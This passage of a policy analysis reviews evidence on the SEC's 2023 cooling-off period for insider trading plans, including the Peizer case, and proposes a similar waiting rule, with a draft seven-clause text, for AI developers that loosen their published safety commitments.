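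Insiders reported an adoption date for only about half of their plan sales before the amendments, when doing so was voluntary, and for about 80% afterwards. Larcker's team had used a different form that required the date, and found that 58% of sales came within 90 days of adoption. That form covers only a small fraction of insider sales, but the comparison suggests that 31.1% may be too low and the true drop larger.

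Most of the sales that insiders would once have made in the first 90 days after adopting a plan now come between days 90 and 120. This timing is weak evidence of their motives, because an executive who wants cash for a house will also sell on the first day the rule allows.

### What share prices did after the sales

Before the amendments, shares tended to rise until an insider sold under a plan and then fall. Abnormal returns after plan sales were negative on average, a sign that some sellers had inside information. After the amendments, these returns were slightly positive.

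Markets also changed in 2023, so Kim and colleagues used insiders' sales outside 10b5-1 plans as a comparison. They measured abnormal returns over 30 and 180 days, and how often insiders sold before a quarter in which earnings fell short of analysts' average forecast.

| Change after the amendments, in percentage points | Plan sales | Sales outside plans | Plan sales relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
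| Abnormal return over 30 days | +1.9 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Abnormal return over 180 days | +6.3 | +2.2 | +3.9 |
| Share of sales made before an earnings miss | −3.4 | +2.0 (not significant) | −5.4 |

The last column adjusts for the quarter of each sale, so it doesn't exactly match the gap between the other two. On the median plan sale of about $335,000, an improvement of 3.9 points means the insider avoided about $13,000 less in losses, with a 95% range of roughly $3,000 to $23,000.

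A change in investors' beliefs could also explain the improvement. If investors came to trust plan sales after 2023, they would stop marking shares down when they learned of one, and returns would look better even if insiders knew as much as before. To check this, Kim and colleagues looked at the day of the trade, usually a day or two before the public learns that an insider has sold. They estimated how far the share price moved for a given amount of net buying or selling in each five-minute interval, because prices usually move more when some traders have private information.

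On this measure, the price impact on days with plan sales fell relative to days with other insider sales. This is only modest evidence that plan sales now carry less private information, because the result is borderline in one of two versions and the measure covers all trading in the share that day, not just the insider's.

Executives might also profit without insider trading, by using public information to recognize that investors have overvalued their company. Kim and colleagues therefore looked separately at shares with low short interest, meaning few investors had borrowed and sold them to bet on a fall. These shares are less likely to be obviously overpriced. The improvement relative to sales outside plans was 1.5 points over 30 days and 3.9 over 180, about the same as in the whole sample. A decline in selling overpriced shares therefore probably doesn't explain the result, although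 an executive could spot overpricing that short sellers had missed.

Limit orders, rather than inside information, may explain some of the earlier pattern. Sen (2008), in *Are Pre-planned Insider Sales Strategically Timed?*, showed that these orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price reaches a set level, can produce the same pattern by themselves. They lead to sales after the price has risen, and the usual methods then misestimate how the price moves afterwards. However, limit orders could explain a change in 2023 only if insiders' use of them or the behaviour of the market also changed.

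The S&P 500 fell by about 25% between January and October 2022, while the period after the amendments was mostly a strong bull market. When Kim and colleagues left out sales made during the 2022 decline, the improvement in returns became slightly larger, but it became much smaller when they extended the pre-amendment period back to 2006.

| Years before the amendments used for comparison | Change in 180-day return, plan sales | Relative to sales outside plans |
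|---|---|---|
| 2021 to early 2023 | +6.3 | +3.9 |
| The same, without the 2022 bear market | +7.1 | +5.3 |
| 2006 to early 2023 | +3.2 | +0.6 (not significant) |

The effect on sales before earnings misses also disappears in the longer sample. Plan sales seem to have been unusually suspicious just before the amendments. From 2021 to early 2023, 180-day returns after plan sales were 2.0 percentage points lower than after other insider sales, but over the full period from 2006 they were 1.5 points higher. Suspicious plan sales may therefore have declined even without the amendments.

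There are also good reasons to prefer the shorter comparison, since markets and enforcement in 2006 differed greatly from those in 2024, and the SEC would be expected to act during a bad period. Still, the 3.9-point figure is better evidence that plan sales improved after 2021–2023 than that the waiting period caused an improvement of that size.

### Whether early sellers moved their trades elsewhere

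Critics had warned that executives would abandon plans if they had to wait. The share of insider sales made under plans fell from 52.5% to 50.3%. The true decline was probably somewhat larger, because some insiders didn't label their plan sales before the tick box existed. But the share had peaked at 61% in the third quarter of 2021 and was already falling before the amendments took effect.

Kim and colleagues then looked at insiders who, at least once before the amendments, had sold within 90 days of adopting a plan. They call these insiders "potential abusers", a broad label that covers the sellers in 69% of the sales they could classify. After the amendments, the share of sales made under plans fell 8.6 percentage points more for the potential abusers than for other insiders. These insiders made far fewer plan sales, while the number of their other sales stayed fairly stable. On the whole,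 they seem to have given up some early plan sales without replacing them with sales outside plans.

The sales they did make outside plans still look suspicious. The 30-day return after these sales worsened by 2.3 percentage points relative to other insiders' sales outside plans. The comparison covered fewer than 9,000 sales, and the 180-day result was not significant, but the 30-day result suggests that the rule worked less well where insiders did not need its protection.

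The 180-day return after plan sales rose by 6.1 points for early sellers and by 10.6 points for insiders who had not sold early. If the wait itself had caused the improvement, early sellers should have improved most, because they were the ones who had to change their behaviour. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant, but it is in the opposite direction. Other parts of the amendments, such as the certification and the limits on multiple plans, applied to both groups and may have contributed to the improvement.

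### A study that found no fall in executives' gains

*Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten, 2025), however, found that executives' abnormal returns did not decline after the amendments closed loopholes in the rule. The study linked 158,000 sales by executives to the dates they adopted their plans. Before the amendments, executives earned substantial abnormal returns on what the study calls "loophole trades", including sales under single-trade plans and sales soon after adoption. The February 2026 version reaches the same conclusion.

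An unchanged average is puzzling at first, because removing the most profitable trades should lower the average loss that executives avoid by selling. Suppose 30% of sales use the loophole and avoid a 5% loss, while the rest avoid a 1% loss. The average is 2.2%. If the loophole sales become ordinary ones, the average falls to 1%. It stays at 2.2% only if executives find another way to avoid the same losses.

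One explanation that Divakaruni and colleagues consider plausible is that executives shifted opportunistic trading "toward the rule's margin", to trades that the rule only just permits. An executive might wait 91 days instead of ten and trade on information that is still secret by then, or split a single trade in two, as law firms had warned. The cluster of sales between 90 and 120 days is consistent with this explanation, but also with executives simply being impatient to sell.

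Their other explanation is that companies or executives were already policing themselves. If loophole trades in the example made up only 3% of sales, the average before the amendments would be 1.12%, and a fall to 1% would be hard to detect. Self-policing can't have been universal, since nearly a third of the dated plan sales in Kim's data came within 90 days. But many of those early sales may not have been based on inside information, and stopping them would not have reduced anyone's gains from it.

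The two studies could disagree partly because they cover different sales. Kim and colleagues include directors as well as executives, and their main results on returns include plan sales with no known adoption date. They have adoption dates for only 54,104 sales, about a third as many as Divakaruni and colleagues, whose sample may be larger because it covers more years or counts small transactions separately. Kim and colleagues combine an insider's sales on the same day. Covering more years could by itself shrink the estimated effect, as it did when Kim and colleagues extended their sample back to 2006.

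The result also depends on the comparison group. Kim and colleagues find a clear improvement when they compare plan sales with sales outside plans, but no significant difference when they compare early sellers' plan sales with those of other plan users. Researchers who made only the second comparison could conclude that closing the loopholes had done little.

The period over which researchers measure returns can also affect the results. If executives switched to trading on inside information that takes longer to come out, the losses they avoided might not show up within 30 days, and the amendments would look more successful than they were. A 180-day window should catch more of these losses. Kim and colleagues found a larger improvement over 180 days than over 30, which is some evidence against a large shift of this kind.

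The studies all find that a clear, fixed wait changes when insiders trade, and that nearly all insiders comply. Their findings differ on whether insiders now profit less from inside information. Kim and colleagues have the more detailed evidence of a decline, but its size depends heavily on which years are compared. An average return per sale doesn't measure the total gain, which also depends on how much insiders sell. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2022 that insiders who sold within 60 days of adopting a plan gained $500 million more than if they had waited three months. Much of that gain may since have disappeared, or executives may have recovered it through later sales.

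### Prosecutors and company lawyers

Fear of prosecution may also have changed how insiders traded. On 1 March 2023, two days after the amendments took effect, US authorities announced the first criminal case over trades made under a plan. They accused Terren Peizer, chief executive of the healthcare company Ontrak, of starting to sell three days after adopting a plan while he knew about the loss of a major customer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this fear from that of the amendments. The case could have deterred people who had never sold early, which might help explain why their sales improved as well.

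Honigsberg and Jackson accept that opportunistic trading declined but argue that companies' compliance departments may be partly responsible. Companies apply insider trading law through internal policies, such as regular trading bans, that are often stricter than the law. Earlier research found that insiders traded much less on private information where a company's general counsel actively supervised them.

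Companies had several reasons to tighten their trading policies before 2023. In September 2020, then SEC chair Jay Clayton urged them to consider waiting periods for trading plans. In 2021, the SEC sued Matthew Panuwat, a manager at a drug company, alleging that he had bought shares in a similar company after learning confidentially that his employer was about to be taken over. A judge let the case proceed, relying partly on the employer's trading policy. After each of these developments, law firms told clients to review their policies. In November 2022, Morrison & Foerster advised clients to adopt cooling-off periods before the SEC required them.

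Kim and colleagues found the clearest improvement at companies where early selling had been common, and took this as a sign that the amendments worked best where controls were weak. Honigsberg and Jackson point out that these companies also had the most room to improve their controls. The difference between the two groups was also proportionally smaller over a longer period. The improvement relative to sales outside plans was 2.3 points over 30 days at companies with more early selling and 0.7 at the others, compared with 8.5 and 7.0 over 180 days.

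The compliance explanation accounts for returns better than for timing. If many companies had followed the advice and introduced waits early, the share of sales within 90 days would have fallen gradually during 2021 and 2022. Instead it stayed near 30% until the SEC's rule took effect. Law firms' advice also doesn't show whether companies followed it. With data on when each company changed its policy, researchers could test the explanation directly by checking whether returns improved at that time or in early 2023.

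These explanations are compatible. The amendments may have worked partly by giving company lawyers a reason to ask more questions before approving a plan. If so, a waiting rule would have less effect in an industry where nobody has the job of asking such questions.

### Whether share prices became less accurate

Some economists argue that insider trading has the benefit of moving share prices closer to what the company is worth. If the amendments stopped informed sales, prices might have become less accurate.

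Kim and colleagues tested this with variance ratios. If a share price already reflects everything traders know, its next movement should be unpredictable, and the variance of its returns should grow in proportion to time, so the variance over 15 seconds should be three times the variance over five seconds. A larger departure from this proportion suggests a less efficient price. After the amendments, the departures grew more at companies where early selling had been common than at other companies. The difference was statistically significant for four of the five pairs of intervals but small, between 0.005 and 0.014 on a scale where zero is perfect efficiency.

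Pengfei Ye, Qingsheng Zeng and Cheng Zhang compared companies whose insiders used trading plans with companies whose insiders did not. They found no significant change in any of five measures of price efficiency, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (2025). The measures included whether prices moved randomly, how much company-specific information they reflected and how likely the shares were to be mispriced.

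Outsiders' research may have made up for the information that insiders' trades no longer revealed. When insiders trade less on inside information, other investors have more to gain from doing their own research. After the amendments, requests for the affected companies' filings on the SEC's website rose significantly, even excluding requests for insiders' trade reports.

The results are compatible because Kim and colleagues compared companies that used plans with each other and measured price movements over seconds and minutes. Those movements also depend on the mechanics of trading and are weak evidence of whether a price reflects a lost customer or a delayed product. On this evidence, any loss of price accuracy is probably small.

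Ye and colleagues also found that, at companies that stopped using plans after the amendments, earlier plan sales had predicted falls in the share price. This suggests that these companies left mainly because opportunistic selling had become harder, not because the new rules drove away honest executives. More companies started using plans than before, and these newcomers showed no sign of opportunism. This is consistent with the small fall in plans' share of sales, because insiders who used to sell early can use plans less even as more companies adopt them.

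### Gifts and option awards

The amendments also changed some reporting rules without imposing a wait. Insiders must now report gifts of stock within two days, which makes it harder to backdate a gift to a day when the price was high and claim a larger tax deduction. The average delay before disclosure fell from 54.8 days to 4.8. For gifts worth more than $10 million, the stock's return over the 180 days after the gift was 15.4 percentage points higher than before the amendments, as one would expect if insiders had previously picked the best dates in hindsight. Kim and colleagues found no similar rise when they included gifts of all sizes.

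The deadline for reporting gifts may have had an unexpected drawback. *Insider Reporting of Gifts* (2026) reports that companies whose insiders used to concentrate their gifts on days with unusually high share prices cut research and development significantly after the reform, compared with other companies. One study is not enough to establish such a surprising effect.

Stock option awards, which are subject to a new reporting rule, show that a change in timing need not mean less abuse. Companies made 13.1% of option awards close to financial reports or earnings announcements before the amendments, and 9.3% afterwards. But those earlier awards showed no sign of abuse. Shares did slightly worse than the market in the 30 days after them, which is the opposite of what an executive receiving options would want. Companies apparently moved the awards to avoid suspicion, without giving up any measurable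 gain.

### Measuring success without a share price

Researchers could not run even these disputed tests on AI developers, because share prices would not show whether a developer used inside knowledge when it loosened a commitment. A listed developer's shares might rise after a loosening because investors expected an earlier launch, whether or not the launch was safe. Researchers could count how many loosened commitments took effect within 90 days of their announcement. Under a waiting rule that number would probably fall to near zero, as it did for early plan sales, but this would show only that developers were waiting. Researchers would also have far fewer cases to study, with a handful of policy revisions a year instead of tens of thousands of share sales. The closest substitute would be to check whether each new model would have met the old commitment, which requires an outsider with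 access to the test results. Lawmakers would need to require that access when they introduced the wait, because otherwise they could not tell whether the rule had done more than delay the changes.

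## Who has to wait, and what happens to those who do not

A waiting rule must apply to someone and give them a reason to obey it. The SEC's rule does both for individual executives, but a safety framework belongs to a company. The fourth premise, that somebody can enforce the wait, therefore depends on whether lawmakers can apply such a rule to companies and impose consequences for ignoring it.

### Why the SEC left companies out

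A company that buys back its own shares can profit from inside information just as an executive can. Suppose its shares trade at $40 and it is about to announce a contract that will lift them to $50. If it buys a million shares first, the shareholders who sell miss out on $10 million. That gain goes to the remaining shareholders, who often include the executives who ordered the purchase. In January 2022 the SEC therefore proposed that companies wait 30 days before trading under a new or changed plan.

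More than thirty companies, law firms and business groups objected to the proposed 30-day wait for companies. Companies use trading plans to keep buying their own shares during periods when they would otherwise have to stop, and the objectors said a wait would force these purchases into shorter periods and could make prices more volatile. They also argued that existing law already protected investors, and some said the SEC had shown no evidence of companies abusing the plans. Supporters of the wait included public pension funds and the state securities regulators' association, which thought 30 days was too short and asked for 120.

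The SEC dropped the proposal "at this time", saying it needed further consideration. But it pointed out that a company trading in its own shares is an insider, with the same duty to disclose or abstain as other insiders, and that its trades are often large enough to do investors significant harm.

An AI developer changing its safety framework is in the position of the company, which the SEC's rule exempts from waiting, so a word-for-word copy of the rule would exempt the party that most needs to wait. The main reason for the exemption is that a company may want to buy its shares every day for months, but a developer has no similar need to keep loosening its commitments. Existing law also gives less reason to exempt developers. A company that buys its shares on inside information breaks the law even if it doesn't have to wait first, whereas a developer that loosens a voluntary commitment because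 of inside knowledge may break no law.

The objection about evidence does apply to AI developers, because chance could explain much of the pattern in when they revise their commitments. Lawmakers would be acting on less evidence than the SEC had about executives.

Rule 10b5-1 has a separate defence for organisations, which applies if the person who made the trading decision did not know the inside information and the organisation had reasonable policies to prevent insider trading. A bank, for example, can keep its traders away from colleagues who advise on mergers. An AI developer could similarly keep test results from the people who write its safety framework, but this would make the framework worse, because they need those results to see which commitments work.

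### Signing that you know nothing

Directors and officers must now certify in their trading plans that they know of no material nonpublic information and are acting in good faith. The SEC originally wanted a separate certificate, but accepted a suggestion to put the certification in the plan. Many commenters thought even this unnecessary, because brokers usually ask for a similar statement. The SEC replied that no rule required brokers to ask.

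The SEC wanted the certification to make executives think about what they know and take responsibility for judging whether it is material. An executive can ask a lawyer what counts as material, but the judgement is her own. The certification doesn't change what she may know when she adopts a plan, and the SEC said when proposing it that it would not be an independent basis for liability.

An executive can often find a day when she can honestly certify that she knows nothing important that investors don't, such as just after her company publishes its results, if no merger or other major news is pending. An AI developer may never have such a day, because it nearly always has another model in training or testing, and its leaders know things about that model that the public doesn't. If the law copied the SEC's wording, honest leaders could never revise their safety framework, while less careful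 ones would treat the certification as a formality.

A narrower statement would be easier to sign. The chief executive could certify that she knows of no model, finished or in training, that the old commitment would restrict and the new one would not. She could sign this even if she knew a great deal about the next model, as long as that model would satisfy the old commitment. Before Anthropic's insider edit of May 2025, for example, its chief executive would have had to decide whether the company could protect Claude Opus 4 to the old standard.

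This version also has a drawback. A developer often discovers that a commitment is pointless because the commitment is about to delay a model. That developer could not sign, even if its reasons were good, so it should be able to name the model and publish the relevant test results instead.

The Maryland state bar's committee on securities law made a similar suggestion to the SEC, proposing that executives have the defence if their inside information would be public, or no longer important, by the time of the trade. The SEC refused because an executive would find it hard to predict when others at the company would disclose the information. That objection is weaker for AI because the developer controls when it publishes its test results and can promise to publish them before the wait ends.

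Who signs the statement also matters, because the chief executive may not know the latest test results and the officer responsible for the framework may not know the launch plans. A statement signed by only one of them can be honest and still leave out what the company knows. Having both sign after checking with the teams that train and test the models would be safer. The statement should also give the date of the most recent tests, because a developer could otherwise postpone testing until after the signature.

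A fixed wait avoids most of these problems because its length doesn't depend on what anybody knows. To check that a developer has waited, an enforcer needs the announcement date, the launch date and the old text. The certificate would be useful, but the wait should not depend on it.

### A condition of a defence

An executive who sells under a plan before the cooling-off period ends loses only the Rule 10b5-1 defence, so her accuser must still prove that she knew inside information and intended to deceive. If she had no inside information, she has little to fear, which may be why some insiders still sell early under newer plans.

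With a fixed wait, the SEC can show that an executive has lost the defence without proving what she knew, but it still needs that proof to punish her. The one criminal prosecution based exclusively on trading plans shows how much work such proof can take.

### United States v. Peizer

Terren Peizer founded Ontrak, which provided behavioural health services to members of health insurance plans. In spring 2021 he moved from chief executive to executive chairman and remained the largest shareholder. Most of this account of his trades comes from the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023), whose central allegations a jury later accepted.

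At the end of February 2021, Ontrak's largest customer, the insurer Aetna, gave notice that it was leaving. Ontrak announced this on 1 March, and its shares fell by nearly 46%, which cost Peizer about $280 million on paper. The largest remaining customer was another insurer, Cigna, which had a three-year contract worth $90 million but could leave with 30 days' notice.

By May, Cigna had already cut the number of patients it referred to Ontrak from several thousand a month to about 50. It had also told Ontrak that their contract would have to be renegotiated on terms less favourable to Ontrak. Ontrak's chief executive kept Peizer informed, and after one update, on 24 April, Peizer wrote in a message, "This feels eerily like Aetna".

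On 4 May Peizer asked a broker to set up a plan to sell about $19 million of Ontrak shares. Until then, according to public filings, he had sold Ontrak shares only twice since 2003, for about $338,000 in total. The broker required a cooling-off period, so Peizer went the same day to a second broker, who did not require one but warned him that skipping the usual 30 days could look improper. Peizer insisted on selling as soon as possible.

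Peizer adopted the plan on 10 May, in the name of an investment company he owned, and began selling the next day. On 18 May Cigna told Ontrak that it intended to end the contract by the end of the year, and Peizer heard about it that day. Ontrak did not tell the public. Peizer kept selling until 20 July, for a total of about 585,000 shares and $18.9 million.

On 13 August Ontrak's lead negotiator told Peizer that Cigna would probably end the contract formally. About an hour later, Peizer adopted a second plan. He began selling under it on the next trading day and sold 45,000 shares over three days for about $900,000. On 19 August Ontrak announced that Cigna had left, and the shares fell by about 44%. Prosecutors calculated that the two plans had saved him about $12.5 million.

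Prosecutors also alleged that he made four false certifications. For each plan, he told both Ontrak's finance chief and the broker that he was not trading on inside information or did not have any. The certifications did not stop him, but they later gave prosecutors specific statements to compare with his messages.

The authorities announced the charges against Peizer on 1 March 2023. The SEC (2023), which sued him in a parallel civil case, said its investigation came from a project that used data to look for suspicious trading under Rule 10b5-1 plans. In February 2024, Peizer asked the court to dismiss the indictment. According to the law firm Cadwalader, he argued in part that Ontrak's earlier public disclosures undercut the government's case, but the court let the case continue.

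In June 2024, after a ten-day trial in Los Angeles, the jury found him guilty of one count of securities fraud and two of insider trading. No rule required a wait in 2021. The evidence against him still included his refusal to wait despite warnings from both brokers, a senior Ontrak executive and lawyers, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Chairman of Nevada-Based Publicly Traded Health Care Company Found Guilty*.

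A year later the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, fined him $5.25 million and ordered him to forfeit more than $12.7 million (Department of Justice, *Former Chairman and CEO of Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced*). His lawyer told Fortune (2025) that he would appeal and that the trial evidence showed he had not committed insider trading.

President Trump pardoned him in January 2026 (MLex, *Healthcare CEO pardoned by Trump over insider trading scheme*, 16 January 2026). On 25 March the judge dismissed the judgment and cancelled the forfeiture, according to King & Spalding (2026), the firm that defended him. The pardon did not cover fines or restitution he had already paid, according to Willkie's *SEC dismisses insider trading case against former healthcare CEO* (2026).

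The SEC's civil case continued for almost seven months after the pardon. Singh (2026) reported in *SEC drops insider trading suit against ex-healthcare executive pardoned by Trump* that the agency said on 7 August it was moving to dismiss that case too. The dismissal is permanent, though the SEC said it did not necessarily reflect its position in any other case. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Enforcers Ease Up on Fraudsters After Trump Criminal Pardons* describes similar dismissals after Trump granted clemency to other defendants. According to the same article, a pardon does not technically remove civil liability, and investors can still sue.

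### What a 90-day wait would have changed

Dunshee (2026) writes in *Rule 10b5-1 Plans* that these events are unlikely to recur now that directors and officers must wait 90 days. This is clearly right about the second plan. A 90-day wait from 13 August would have ended on 11 November, long after Ontrak's announcement, so sales under that plan would have avoided no losses.

The wait's effect on the first plan is less clear. Ninety days from 10 May was 8 August, but if Ontrak had filed its next quarterly report on 9 August, 40 days after the quarter ended, the wait would have ended on 11 August. Peizer could then have started selling on 12 August, a week before the announcement. At the plan's rate of 11,000 shares a day, he would have sold about 55,000 shares in those five trading days instead of 585,000, a reduction of about nine tenths. That reduction depends on the plan having spread out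 the sales. He could have arranged to sell everything on 12 August, although so large a sale would probably have pushed the price down.

He still would not have had a valid defence, because he knew about Cigna's complaints when he signed. A prosecutor would have had to prove that he knew, using the same messages and witnesses. The wait would mainly have reduced what he could gain before anyone investigated.

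The case also shows why voluntary waits are weak. The first broker's requirement delayed Peizer by less than a day, because he could switch to another broker. Since 2023, an executive who wants the defence has not been able to avoid the wait by changing brokers. An AI developer that adopted a waiting rule by itself would be like the first broker, because customers and investors in a hurry could turn to a rival that had no such rule.

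### What state law already requires of AI developers

Executives who skip the wait are still subject to the ban on insider trading, which existed long before the SEC added the wait. The closest thing to such a ban for AI developers is in California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

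This last provision turns a voluntary promise into something like a legal duty for as long as the promise is in the framework. A developer that promises strong security and then launches without it may owe a penalty. But if the developer deletes the promise from its framework the day before the launch, it has followed the framework and only has to publish the new text and its reasons within thirty days.

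The ban on false statements doesn't close this gap, because a developer that loosens a commitment and says so has told the truth. A developer might break the law by calling a major change minor, but California excuses good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, so the attorney general would have to show why the description was unreasonable. The ban would have more force if the chief executive had to certify that no model in training needed the looser text, since a false certificate could itself break the law. This certificate could matter more for AI developers than the SEC's does for executives, because the SEC did not intend its certificate to create liability by itself.

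New York's RAISE Act is similar. It prohibits false or misleading statements and requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The report includes details such as the model's release date and intended uses. Developers can publish it on launch day, so the requirement gives outsiders no time to react. Enforcement starts in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

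Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. Auditors could be well placed to enforce a wait if they can see internal records and check each launch against the framework in force that day. But with annual audits, they might not discover an early launch until months later. They would also need a rule requiring the wait, because if the framework allows immediate changes, an auditor could correctly report that the developer complied with it throughout.

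### The White House Accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

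Adding a waiting period to those standards would be the quickest way to apply one to several leading developers at once, and it would reduce their fear of losing ground to a rival that doesn't wait. But a company that broke a voluntary standard would mainly risk embarrassment and a worse relationship with the government. It could also withdraw and be as free as it was before it signed. The accord could show whether a waiting period is workable, but it does not supply the missing ban.

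### Securities fraud and a listed developer

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it now has to be careful about what it tells investors. Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, covers untrue statements of important facts and omissions that make other statements misleading. The SEC notes that the Rule 10b5-1 defence for trading plans covers insider trading claims, not claims about untrue statements.

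Suppose a listed developer tells investors on 1 March that it will not launch a model without strong security, although its leaders have already decided to drop that promise in April. Investors could argue that the statement was misleading. Their case would be much weaker if the leaders meant it in March and changed their minds in April, because abandoning a sincere promise does not make it a lie. Silence is even harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that an omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company said misleading.

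Companies can also reduce the risk by warning investors that their policies may change. An investor who knew that Anthropic calls its safety policy a living document would struggle to claim that the company had deceived her by revising it.

Securities law is also a poor fit here because it protects investors, and the people put at greater risk when a developer drops a safeguard may own no shares in the company. Investors who sue for fraud have to show that it lost them money. If the developer launches early without the safeguard, its shares may rise, so investors would have a claim mainly if the launch went badly and the shares fell.

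The law pressures developers to disclose what they know, as Anthropic did in its draft prospectuses. These disclosures could help outsiders during a waiting period but would not make the developer wait.

### Protection in return for waiting

Lawmakers could copy the structure of the securities rule by pairing a ban with a defence. The ban would bar a developer from doing something its framework prohibited until recently, while the developer knows important facts about the model that the public does not. The defence would protect a developer that announced the change and then waited for the set period. Since developers nearly always have inside knowledge, they would have a strong reason to wait, just as executives do.

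But an exact copy would have a serious flaw, because the ban would end once the secret was public. If an AI developer published a worrying test result on 31 March, it could launch the model on 1 April without the safeguard it had just dropped. The public would know about the danger but would have had only a day to respond.

The ban should therefore apply to breaking a published commitment before the waiting period for changing it is over, regardless of what the developer is keeping secret. The attorney general would not need to prove what anybody knew, and a developer could defend itself by showing that it had waited or that the model met the old commitment anyway.

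California could enforce a wait by amending SB 53 so that the old text still counts as the developer's framework until the wait ends. It would not need a new offence, because it already penalises developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. The fourth premise is false under current law because nobody can make a developer wait, but such an amendment could make it true for every large developer the law covers.

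Waiting should protect a developer only from a claim that it changed its commitment too quickly, not from a claim that its model injured someone. Otherwise, a developer could use three months' notice to escape responsibility for a dangerous product.

The penalty would also have to be larger. California's rules for large developers apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for any of them. Peizer faced prison and had to pay about $18 million, more than the $12.5 million in losses he had avoided. A developer that could gain hundreds of millions of dollars by launching a month early might simply pay the penalty. Lawmakers could tie the penalty to revenue from the model, or let a court block the launch until the wait ended.

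Somebody must also be willing to use these powers. Federal prosecutors spent years on Peizer's case and won it, but the president then pardoned him. A presidential pardon would not cancel a civil penalty under California law, so a state rule would be less exposed to that risk. But only the attorney general can seek the penalties in SB 53, and he or she can decide not to sue. Letting harmed members of the public sue would provide a second route, although they would find it hard to show that an early launch had injured them. A court order to delay the launch would be more useful, if somebody could ask for one before the model was released.

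## A waiting rule for safety commitments, put together and tested

A court could order a developer to delay a launch only if a rule set how long the developer must wait and what it must publish first. No such rule exists for safety frameworks, but several people have called for something similar.

### Earlier proposals

One of the earliest is a principle in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The guide, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asks developers to ensure that changes to a framework don't happen "in a rushed or opaque way". Another idea is for a developer to name a level of ability at which it still knows how to manage the risks, and promise not to go beyond that level until it has published a new commitment and given the public a chance to scrutinise it.

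The closest proposal to a cooling-off period came from the argument over Anthropic's insider edit in May 2025. Greenblatt wrote that people can press for better policies only if they see them in advance, and that developers should avoid substantially weakening a policy just as they apply it. Someone in the same online discussion suggested a public comment period before any change took effect, and thought even a short one might help.

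Other proposals concern what a developer has to explain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends changelogs that give reasons, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell adaptation from weakening, particularly when a change comes near an important launch decision. Zhu wants developers to list every material change and its direction. Obsolete argued that Anthropic should flag any change important enough to involve its outside trust.

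Anthropic's policy allows the company to announce a change and act on it the same day. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 both require the company to publish a new text "prior to or on its effective date".

None of these proposals draws on Rule 10b5-1. The following draft only illustrates what a rule modelled on it could look like.

### A draft in seven clauses

1. A wait begins when a developer announces that it will remove a commitment or change its ability threshold, required safeguard, scope, testing schedule or force, whether by editing the text or by changing a published interpretation.
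2. The old text stays in force until a date fixed in the announcement, at least 90 days later, while anything stricter in the new text applies at once.
3. The announcement must list every change, and the change lapses unless the developer publishes, at least 30 days before the effective date, how each affected model measures up to the old text.
4. Altering a pending change restarts the wait for that commitment, but not for others.
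5. A developer may have only one change pending for each commitment, and if it withdraws the change it must announce it again and wait again.
6. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework must certify, on the day of the announcement and again on the effective date, that they have named every model, finished or in training, that needs the looser text.
7. The old text covers training, internal use and release until the effective date, and a model already in training by then but missing from the publication stays under the old text until 30 days after the developer adds it.

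An outside body could waive the old text if following it would be dangerous, but there would be no other exceptions.

The 90 days are the SEC's minimum wait for directors and officers. The 30 days come from Anthropic, which asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days of receiving them. Lawmakers could instead tie the wait to the next risk report, as the SEC does with the next financial report. But Anthropic publishes risk reports only every three to six months, and they don't have to cover every model in training.

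A change lapses if the developer doesn't publish the assessment in time. Otherwise, the developer could control when the change took effect by delaying publication. It could announce a loosening in January, withhold the assessment until June, when it had a model that the old text wouldn't allow, and then wait only 30 days.

### How much time a developer can save

Suppose a model is ready to launch but doesn't meet an existing commitment. Meeting it would take S days, and a looser commitment would take effect after W days. Loosening the commitment would save the developer S − W days if W is shorter than S, and no time otherwise.

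| Days needed to meet the old commitment (S) | Saved with no wait | Saved with a 14-day wait | Saved with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 46 | 0 |
| 219 | 219 | 205 | 129 |
| 700 | 700 | 686 | 610 |

The middle row is based on Anthropic, which published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards on 15 October 2024 and activated the safeguards 219 days later. A developer starting from nothing may need longer, because Anthropic said in October 2024 that many of the security measures were already in place. S may have no known value for the strongest protections. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, thinks the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND is currently impossible to reach.

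A 90-day wait therefore removes the incentive to loosen a commitment that the developer could soon meet, such as finishing a test or writing a report. It does little to discourage loosening a commitment to build a safeguard that would take years. In those cases, the wait would help only if outsiders acted on the notice.

A wait shorter than the time saved can still deter a developer from loosening a commitment, because loosening can also damage the developer's reputation. If each day's delay costs $10 million and the developer values the lost trust at $200 million, loosening is worthwhile only if it saves more than 20 days after subtracting the wait. A wait of at least 40 days would therefore be enough if S is 60, but it would have to be at least 680 days if S is 700.

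Developers often won't know S in advance. Suppose a safeguard has a 90% chance of taking 30 days and a 10% chance of taking 700. Without a wait, loosening saves an average of 97 days. With a 90-day wait, it still saves an average of 61 days, all from the 700-day case. The developer would have a reason to announce the loosening as insurance while it kept working on the safeguard. Limiting the developer to one pending change with a fixed date restricts this but doesn't rule it out.

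### The May 2025 edit under the draft

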